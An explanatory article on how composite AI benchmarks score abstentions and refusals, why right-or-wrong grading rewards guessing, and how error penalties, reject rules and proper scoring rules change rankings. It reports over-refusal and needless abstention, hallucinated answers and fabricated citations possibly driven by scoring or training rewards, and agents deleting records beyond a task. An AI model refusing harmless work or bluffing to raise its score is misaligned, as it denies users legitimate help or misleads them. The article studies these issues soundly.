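# Composite AI benchmark scores and the trade between caution and capability

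## Composite scores, abstentions and refusals

A composite score combines several measurements of an AI model into a single number, usually a weighted average. Testers use these scores to rank models. Most of the measurements count correct answers or finished tasks, so a model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure, or declines a dangerous request, will have a lower count than a model that always tries to answer. If the score gives no credit for avoiding mistakes, the model that always tries ranks higher, even though the cautious model may make far fewer mistakes and many users would prefer it for that reason.

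### Benchmarks, leaderboards and composites

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset supplies the questions or tasks, and the metric turns a model's responses into a number. The practice is older than machine learning. Buyers once ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which to buy.

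A leaderboard is an online table that ranks models by their benchmark results. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) counted 1,045 leaderboards just for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Some leaderboards use fixed test sets, while others, known as arenas, collect votes from people who compare the models' outputs.

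An operator who runs many tests and wants one ranking has to combine the results somehow. With a weighted average, if a model scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ on n tests, and the operator assigns weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ that add up to 1, the composite is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In a composite score, a gain on one test can offset a loss on another, and the total alone does not show whether this happened. The Intelligence Index, a prominent composite from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, averages nine evaluations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, although it trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11 points on research-level physics problems.

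Other ways of combining tests let strong results offset weak ones less than averaging does. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain average with several alternatives, including the mean win rate, which depends only on which model beats which on each test, not by how much. Using a leaderboard of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, the paper calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on directly to bring it to the top. The median model would need 13 tasks under the plain average and 22 under the mean win rate. So under averaging, very large gains on a little over half the tasks can make up for an unremarkable record on the rest.

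### Who uses the scores

Publishers of rankings openly address buyers. On its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis invites visitors to choose the best model and provider for their needs, and Microsoft offers leaderboards to customers of its Foundry model catalogue for much the same purpose. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, the US standards body NIST also names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the people who use evaluation reports.

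Journalists like a single number because it gives them a story. When the French company Mistral released Large 4, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) led with the model's Intelligence Index score of 38, which put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The article gave less prominence to the model's best result, on a cybersecurity test. An article in Fortune (2025) observed that press coverage often compares models by average benchmark performance, and that three major release announcements at the time did too. Testers also write such headlines, including Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

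The laboratories whose models are ranked also use the rankings. Zhao and colleagues list model producers among the people leaderboards serve, since producers want to know how their work compares. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), scoreboards that count only correct answers dominate both leaderboards and model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model.

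It is harder to establish how much rankings influence people's choices. Gordienko and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but that correlation would also appear if buyers discovered the good models for themselves. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Five had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. The interviewees distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. All eight were academics recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so the interviews provide little evidence about corporate purchasing.

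### Abstaining, refusing and holding back

Abstention means not answering because of uncertainty. To score it, a tester needs questions with known answers and a category besides right and wrong. OpenAI sorts responses to such questions into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Abstaining is a good choice if the model would otherwise have guessed wrong, but not if it would have guessed right.

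Refusal means declining a request because a safety policy or filter forbids it, whether or not the model knows the answer. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen may know the method. To score refusals, a tester needs a set of requests that a model ought to decline, and someone has to judge which requests belong in it, because a factual answer key can't settle that. On an ordinary biology or chemistry test, every question has a correct answer, so a refusal looks like any other failure to answer, whether it comes from the model or from a safety filter that the company has placed around the released product.

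The terminology can make abstentions and refusals hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page of a test of factual knowledge, says there is no penalty for "refusing to answer", by which it means abstaining.

Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, files or a web browser, must also hold back from unsafe actions. An agent that tidies up a customer database might finish the job but also delete a few records it should have left alone. Its closing message may well look fine, so the tester has to inspect the system afterwards. Artificial Analysis does this in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A program checks the final state of the simulated apps against objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the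 start and must stay true.

With this kind of caution, an agent can respect every guardrail and still complete the whole task, whereas abstaining from a question rules out answering it correctly.

The categories overlap in some cases. In AA-Briefcase, another of the company's agent tests, the model works on long business projects and can call a tool to abandon a task it judges impossible. The instructions include a warning against using this tool to avoid difficult work. Abandoning a task this way is a form of abstention, and a tester who looked only for broken guardrails could not score it.

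### When caution becomes a fault

A model that never answered would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Needless abstention, where a model doesn't answer a question it could have got right, is a milder, everyday version of this problem.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how much models know about people, places and other entities, offers evidence both for and against abstention. Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, gave descriptions that matched the facts equally often, 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained more and hallucinated (stated plausible falsehoods) in 30% of cases, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions on the same test, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* warns that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness. The totals don't show how many of these abstentions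 were needless, since some must have replaced wrong answers.

Testing models on questions known to be answerable gives a cleaner measurement. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, abstained on 10% of such questions when given instructions on when to abstain. The whole test had only 50 questions, so 10% is at most five.

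Models can also over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests, usually because they resemble dangerous ones. A programmer's question about how to kill a process on a server is harmless, and so, in all likelihood, is a novelist's question about which poisons a Victorian chemist stocked. Testers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look suspicious, all of which a good model should answer. A test needs both harmless and dangerous requests, because a model could otherwise get full marks by answering everything or by refusing everything.

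Agents can also fail by being too cautious, since an agent that takes no action breaks no guardrails. There is no agreed way to weigh safety against the rest of a model's performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and adds that there is no framework for managing such trade-offs.

### The Bold model and the Careful model

Suppose two models take a test of 100 factual questions. The Bold model answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The Careful model answers 65, gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

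Which of them did better depends on the metric, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the three that matter most here. Write c for the number of correct answers, i for incorrect ones, p for partially correct ones and a for abstentions. Then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the correct answers as a share of all questions.
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.
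- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which runs from −100 to 100.

Neither of the imaginary models gives partial answers, so p is zero for both.

| | Bold model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% (40 of 40) | 22% (10 of 45) |
| Net score | 20 | 45 |

The Bold model leads by 5 points on accuracy but trails by 25 on net score. If the two models gave the same answers to the 65 questions both attempted, then the Bold model's 35 extra answers were 5 right and 30 wrong. Accuracy gives credit for the 5 right answers but scores the 30 wrong ones the same as abstentions.

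The Bold model's hallucination rate of 100% means that it gave a wrong answer every time it lacked the correct one, though 60% of its answers are right. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would also have a rate of 100%, so the rate makes sense only alongside accuracy. Publishers also use different denominators. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give the Bold model 40% and the Careful model 10%.

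Real models show the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is 2 points more accurate, but its net score is −51, compared with −4 for the newer one. Its hallucination rate by the formula above is 99%, compared with 33%.

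The gaps are smaller among the strongest models, but their order still changes with the metric. Artificial Analysis posted AA-Omniscience v1.1 results in autumn 2026, before it added Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in those results, at 68%, but came third on net score, with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

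Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that net score has its own weakness. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have been enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their first round of tests. No model came close to abstaining on everything. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

The Careful model's 35 abstentions are useful only if it would have got most of those questions wrong, which depends on its calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from knowledge, because a model that knows very little can still judge accurately how little it knows. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, seems to have roughly fit this description in the tests by Jackson and colleagues.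 It answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting, which answered 39% correctly.

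## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The Bold model led on accuracy because its 35 extra answers could only raise its score, even though 30 of them were wrong. This happens on any test with binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why language models still state plausible falsehoods. Nature published the paper in April 2026, and OpenAI had released an earlier version in September 2025. Three of the four authors worked at the time for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how these tests are graded because they rank models it sells. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the authors chose the examples and leaderboards.

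The paper explains separately why models start making false statements and why they continue to after further training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and this produces some false statements even if the text contains no errors. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from the rest of the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, and the paper offers its argument about grading as an explanation of why this only partly works.

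### Observation 1

Under binary grading, a model whose best answer has a probability p of being right earns p points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above 0. OpenAI uses the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and names a date at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it did this for 3,650 people, it would earn about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers, while a model that abstained every time would earn 0 points.

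Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1. For a given question, let R be the set of plausible responses and A the abstentions among them. A binary grader g gives every response r a score g(r) of 0 or 1. It gives at least one response a 1, and it gives every abstention a 0. The model knows these rules but not which responses are correct, so its beliefs are a probability distribution ρ over the possible graders. Whatever ρ is, no abstention is among the responses with the highest expected score:

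A ∩ argmax(r ∈ R) E[g(r)] = ∅, where g is drawn from ρ

The proof is short. The expected score of a response is simply the probability that it is correct, Pr[g(r) = 1]. Since every possible grader gives a 1 to some response, these probabilities add up to at least 1:

Σ Pr[g(r) = 1] ≥ Pr[some r has g(r) = 1] = 1

The set of possible responses, R, is finite, so at least one response must have a probability above 0 of being graded correct. That response can't be an abstention, because abstentions score 0 under every grader. Its expected score is therefore higher than that of any abstention.

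The same calculation gives the minimum advantage of guessing over abstaining. With n possible answers, the best guess has at least a 1/n chance of being right, which is 25% on a four-option question. Calibration doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that correctly judges it has a 3% chance of being right should still answer to maximize its expected score.

The proof assumes that the finite set R contains the correct answer, and on an open question that set can be enormous. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests from open-answer tests. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, even a random guess beats abstaining, because it earns 0.25 points on average. On open-answer tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, guessing has an advantage only if the model has some information about the answer. But abstaining never scores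 higher than guessing on either type of test.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA without telling the models how errors would count. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. o4-mini's accuracy was therefore 4.6 points higher. The gap was 2 points in the figures OpenAI published in 2025, which came from a separate run.

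o4-mini gave about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and about 2,400 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra errors for every extra right answer. GPT-5-mini seems to be at least as knowledgeable, since it moved slightly ahead when Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess if unsure.

### Ten evaluations on four leaderboards

Observation 1 would matter little if the most influential tests didn't grade answers as simply right or wrong, so Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in 2025. HELM Capabilities, from a Stanford evaluation project, combined five existing tests. The Open LLM Leaderboard, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, combined six, three of which were also in HELM Capabilities. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each used their own test, which brought the total to ten different tests.

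| Evaluation | Task | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| IFEval | Writing to precise instructions | HELM, Open LLM | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | Partial |
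| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | Open LLM | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software problems | Its own | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | Its own | None |

The multiple-choice tests have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench runs unit tests on the model's code, so a broken fix and an admission of failure both count as unsolved. IFEval asks for things like a summary of at least 300 words without commas. Kalai and colleagues think an abstention could conceivably pass, but is unlikely to.

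WildBench is the exception, because a language model grades each response on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, a 3 or 4 is for a poor response that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 is for a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" doesn't solve the user's problem, so it could well get a 3 or 4, while a helpful-looking answer with an invented fact gets a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording, not from grades given to real abstentions.

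Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, for instance to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. These graders sometimes accept long but incorrect responses. This increases the incentive to bluff, since a wrong answer has some chance of earning a point and a plain abstention has almost none.

The nine-out-of-ten figure covers leaderboards that were chosen for their prominence, so it isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. Prominence is a sensible basis for selection in an argument about incentives, but HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some do give credit for uncertainty. One is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to pick who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ appears on HELM's safety leaderboard, not on the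 capabilities leaderboard that HELM listed first. Ravikumar found the same pattern in four other well-known tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, none of which gives points for abstaining.

None of the four leaderboards has since begun to credit abstention in its ranking. Work on two of them has largely stopped. Hugging Face lists the Open LLM Leaderboard among its archived projects, and HELM has added no new evaluations to its leaderboards since June 2026 and will add none in future, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. In November 2026, SWE-bench still reported only the percentage of tasks that each model solved, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page still ranked models by accuracy. A September update to a continually revised version of the exam replaced some easy questions with harder ones but did not change the ranking method. Testers who wanted to credit abstention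 have mostly built new rankings.

### Why an extra hallucination test may not help

Kalai and colleagues think that adding a hallucination test to the existing ones won't discourage guessing while the main tests remain binary, because a model that abstains more will do better on the new test and worse on all the others. OpenAI's preprint contrasts hallucination with chatbots' habit of opening their replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests.

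Suppose a composite averages ten equally weighted tests, and each model repeats its earlier results on every test. If nine tests are scored by accuracy and the tenth by net score, the Bold model averages 56 and the Careful model 54. The Careful model leads by 25 points on the tenth test but trails by 5 points on each of the other nine, for a total of 45.

But if two of the ten tests reported net score, the Careful model would win by 53 to 52. So the objection holds only if hallucination tests have a small share of the total weight. Kalai and colleagues could reply that most hallucination tests have no share, since they rarely appear on leaderboards. They propose changing how the main tests are graded instead, by penalising errors and telling the model about the penalty.

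### Why calibration error doesn't repair the ranking

Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Its prompt asks models to state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often they are right. Scale Labs found high calibration error and low accuracy in every model when the exam first came out, and it regards that combination as strong evidence of hallucination.

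Kalai and colleagues accept that calibration error and hallucination are loosely connected, but give two extreme cases in which the connection does not hold. A model that answered every question wrongly, stating 0% confidence each time, would have a calibration error of zero despite hallucinating constantly. If it answered every question correctly with the same stated confidence, its calibration error would be 100%. No real model behaves like either, but the cases show that calibration error measures the quality of confidence estimates, not how many false answers users receive. In many applications it would be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to attach a warning, since some users ignore warnings.

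Calibration error also has no effect on a model's rank. In late November 2026, the second and third models on the leaderboard had accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Their calibration errors were 20 and 51. If the third model's developer had reduced its calibration error to 20, the model's stated confidence would have been much more reliable, but its rank would not have changed.

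### When a wrong attempt costs little

Observation 1 concerns scores, and a rule that encourages guessing is harmful only if wrong answers are harmful, which in some tasks they aren't. Mathematicians increasingly have models write proofs in languages such as Lean, where a conventional program checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that a model's mistakes can then waste time and computing power, but can't get an incorrect proof accepted as long as the checker works. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), which describes a system of this kind, predicts that most hallucinations will end with the user receiving no proof. For these tasks, binary grading measures roughly what the user wants, and a model that declined to try hard theorems would be less useful.

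This protection covers the proof but not the statement of the theorem. If the model also wrote the definitions and got one wrong, the checker could approve a valid proof of a theorem the user didn't intend. Unit tests offer weaker protection for software because they catch only some bad fixes, and a developer may spend hours on one they miss.

### Models that do not maximise their scores

Observation 1 describes the best strategy for getting the highest score, but models often don't follow it. GPT-5-mini left most of SimpleQA blank when guessing would have raised its accuracy. Some models make the opposite mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) introduced penalties for wrong answers and found that models kept answering even when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain. On hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, they scored well below the zero they would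 have got by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalties rose, so a loss of that signal doesn't explain why they kept answering.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports a less bleak result, in which leading models abstained more as the penalty grew, though not in the way that would have maximised their scores. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered 1,000 four-option questions with abstaining as a fifth option, and their confidence helped determine when they abstained. So models seem to have usable information about their own uncertainty, but they don't reliably use it to choose the option with the best expected score.

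This weakens any version of the argument in which models reason their way to guessing during a test. But abstaining lowers a model's score whether or not the model is trying to score well, and its developers see the result. Kalai and colleagues locate the pressure to guess mainly in developers' decisions, since developers use scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. In one of their experiments, a method that made four leading models abstain when two of their own answers disagreed reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Developers can resist this pressure, though, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini.

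In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation altogether and blame the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no internal record of its knowledge, so it can't abstain on its own. They conclude that better benchmarks can change only the style of its errors. They recommend an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails.

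Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know" like any other pattern of words, but they deny that the model can tell when to use it. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are evidence against this. When it was allowed to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered, about twice its rate when told to answer everything, so its abstentions must have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong. An external checker may still catch errors that the model misses, at least on subjects for which someone has built a store of facts to check against.

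Showing that grading causes models to make things up is harder. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to do so for a related incentive, the reward that models may get in training for answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, some of which had only the initial training on text. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with later training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the models with later training.

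Both results fit the incentive explanation, but these models may just have been better at following an instruction to provide citations. Another prediction failed, because the increase from later training was no greater on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be responsible, but that this is unproven and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

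## Scoring rules that give credit for not answering

Binary grading gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. A tester can score them differently by deducting points for wrong answers or awarding points for abstentions. The size of the deduction or award determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Engineers and examiners worked out most of the arithmetic decades before anyone ranked language models.

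### The break-even confidence

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this expression is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

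This t is the break-even confidence.

| Error penalty L | Break-even confidence t |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty needed to set a threshold t is L = t / (1 − t). It grows very fast near certainty: a 95% threshold needs a penalty of 19 points, and a 99% threshold needs 99. The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out that OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination gave a penalty of 2 points for a 75% threshold, when the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at 67%.

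A tester who dislikes negative marks can instead give 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should again answer when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier marks of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for a wrong answer. Since the same conversion applies to every model's score, the two versions always rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues use the second version in their experiments because they find it simpler to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

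### What a small penalty does to the ranking

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the Bold model, with 60 right and 40 wrong, scores 60 − 40L, and the Careful model, with 55 right and 10 wrong, scores 55 − 10L. Careful scores higher when 55 − 10L > 60 − 40L, which means L > 1/6.

| Error penalty L | Bold model | Careful model | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
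| 0 | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | −300 | −35 | 0 |

A penalty of 1/6 corresponds to a break-even confidence of 1/7, or about 14%. If the two models agree on the questions they both attempt, 5 of Bold's 35 extra answers were right, which is the same rate. Guesses this inaccurate are worth making only if a wrong answer does very little harm.

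Bold's score falls below zero when L passes 1.5, and Careful's does when L passes 5.5. A model scores above zero exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than t, and that accuracy is 60% for Bold and 85% for Careful. The abstention-reward version can hide the fact that a model's accuracy is below t. At t = 90%, Careful would score 86.5 out of 100, which looks good but is less than the 90 a model would get by abstaining on every question.

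Kalai and colleagues show how a penalty could change a developer's decision. Their method of abstaining when two answers disagree lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%. With an error penalty of 1, the same responses had a net score of 52 with the method and 43 without it. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, but its net score rose from 5 to 28. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern. Nobody had told the models about a penalty in these runs, so the reversal came entirely from the scoring rule.

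### Chow's reject rule

The threshold comes from research on pattern recognition. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits on forms can reject a digit that is hard to read and leave it for a person. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when to reject and derived a general relation between error and rejection rates. Rejecting more inputs leaves fewer errors, but the machine would have got some of the rejected inputs right.

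Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a correct decision has no loss. The average loss from deciding is 1 − p, so the machine should reject whenever p is below 1 − c. This is the same rule with t = 1 − c. A rejection loss of 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of 80% and an error penalty of 4. Ravikumar proposes scoring language models this way and credits the rule to Chow. The only part Ravikumar presents as new is its use on leaderboards, where abstaining currently earns nothing.

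### Deductions in exams

When multiple-choice tests became common, critics complained that candidates could pick up marks by luck. Test-makers responded with formula scoring, which deducts a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching module for people who set exams, gives the usual formula. With R right answers, W wrong ones and k options per question, the score is

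R − W / (k − 1)

The formula assumes that a candidate either knows the answer or guesses at random. With four options, someone guessing at random gets about one question right for every three wrong, so deducting a mark for every three wrong answers cancels the gain. On a test with five options, 25 right and 12 wrong answers give a score of 25 − 12/4 = 22.

Here L is 1/(k − 1), which puts the break-even confidence at 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but any better-informed guess raises the expected score. Frary describes a candidate who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the remaining three should give 5 right and 10 wrong, for a gain of 1⅔ marks. Early instructions nevertheless told candidates not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected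 in 1967 that candidates who ignored the instruction were likely to outscore equally able candidates who obeyed it.

An AI leaderboard that copied the exam formula would therefore do little to encourage caution. On a four-option test, a model that is 30% confident in an answer should still give it. A penalty also doesn't change the ranking if no model ever abstains. A model with accuracy a then scores a − L(1 − a), or (1 + L)a − L, which depends only on accuracy and rises with it. Frary makes the same point about candidates who leave nothing blank.

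Testing researchers have argued about these deductions for decades. According to Frary, experiments found no consistent advantage either way, and both the benefits and the harms were generally minimal. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, agreed that it was usually implausible to assume that candidates either know an answer or guess blindly, but outlined a different assumption under which the deduction is clearly better than counting right answers. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) recommends simply counting right answers. It argues that a candidate who wants the highest expected score never loses by answering, so advice to leave blanks can only hurt, and that good instructions for less calculating candidates are very hard to write. *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005) calls the deduction irrational because test-makers have better alternatives. Simulations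 in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* found similar measurement error under both methods. Each needed about 30% more questions to match the accuracy of a more efficient rule, partly because neither gives the right mark for a blank.

### Risk aversion and the SAT

The break-even formula assumes a candidate who cares only about the average score. A risk-averse candidate may leave a question blank despite a 40% chance of getting it right, even if the break-even chance is only 25%. Deducting marks for errors can then have a different effect from rewarding blanks. The two are equivalent only for risk-neutral candidates, according to *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*.

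Several studies found that penalties for wrong answers lead women to skip more questions than men. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. The women knew as much as the men and were as confident, and differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2021) analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests in which half of the questions gave credit for blanks. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that women left more of those questions blank than men did, and that this lowered the women's scores.

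After Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and gaps in performance narrowed, mainly among high scorers (*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, 2020). By contrast, Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly assigned penalties to questions in a microeconomics exam at a Spanish university and found no harm to women. Women did better than men overall, and especially on the questions with penalties. That study covered one course with just over 500 students, so the Chilean result is probably better evidence about national exams.

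The SAT, a US college entrance exam, deducted points for wrong answers until its 2016 redesign. When the College Board (2014), which runs the exam, announced the change, it described giving points only for correct answers as simpler and more transparent, and encouraged students to pick the best answer to every question. Education Week (2014) reported that the aim was to take some of the strategy out of test-taking. Competition was probably also a factor. The rival ACT had first overtaken the SAT two years before the announcement, and in the class of 2013, 1.8 million students took the ACT and 1.7 million took the SAT. A tutor quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT to introduce new sections, remove penalties* (2014) said that the ACT had never penalised guessing.

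This history is a weaker argument against penalising AI models for wrong answers than it first appears. The SAT tries to measure what students know, so a difference in willingness to guess between two equally knowledgeable students is noise. But a model's wrong answer can mislead a user, while a student's wrong answer on the exam misleads nobody, so a buyer has good reason to want the model's score to reflect its willingness to guess. Many medical schools have similarly kept formula scoring with a "don't know" option, partly because they want future doctors to recognise what they don't know, as *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* explains. *The don't know option in progress testing* reports that the option made the tests a less valid measure of knowledge, but says there is still a case for it when the examiner also wants to assess self-knowledge.

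*The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* reports that risk-averse medical students choose "don't know" even when they have partial knowledge. A model that has learned to abstain too readily would lose points in the same way, and its score would understate what it knows.

### Scoring a stated confidence

When a test uses a single threshold, a model's decision to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where a probability above 88% and one above 96% lead to the same decision.

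A tester can also ask the model for its confidence and score that number, but some scoring methods reward misstating it. Suppose a model earns its stated probability when it is right and 1 minus that probability when it is wrong. A model that is 60% sure would earn 0.52 on average by saying 60%, but 0.60 by saying 100%. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because the model gets its best expected score by stating its actual confidence. The rule is strictly proper if any other stated probability has a lower expected score.

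The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. If the true probability is r, the expected score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), which is smallest when p equals r. For example, if a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.24 when the stated probability is 60% and 0.28 when it is 80%.

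The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores −0.22 if it is right and −1.61 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores −4.61 at 99% confidence and minus infinity at 100%. Ravikumar lists the lack of a lower limit as a drawback because a single score of minus infinity would make a model's average minus infinity too.

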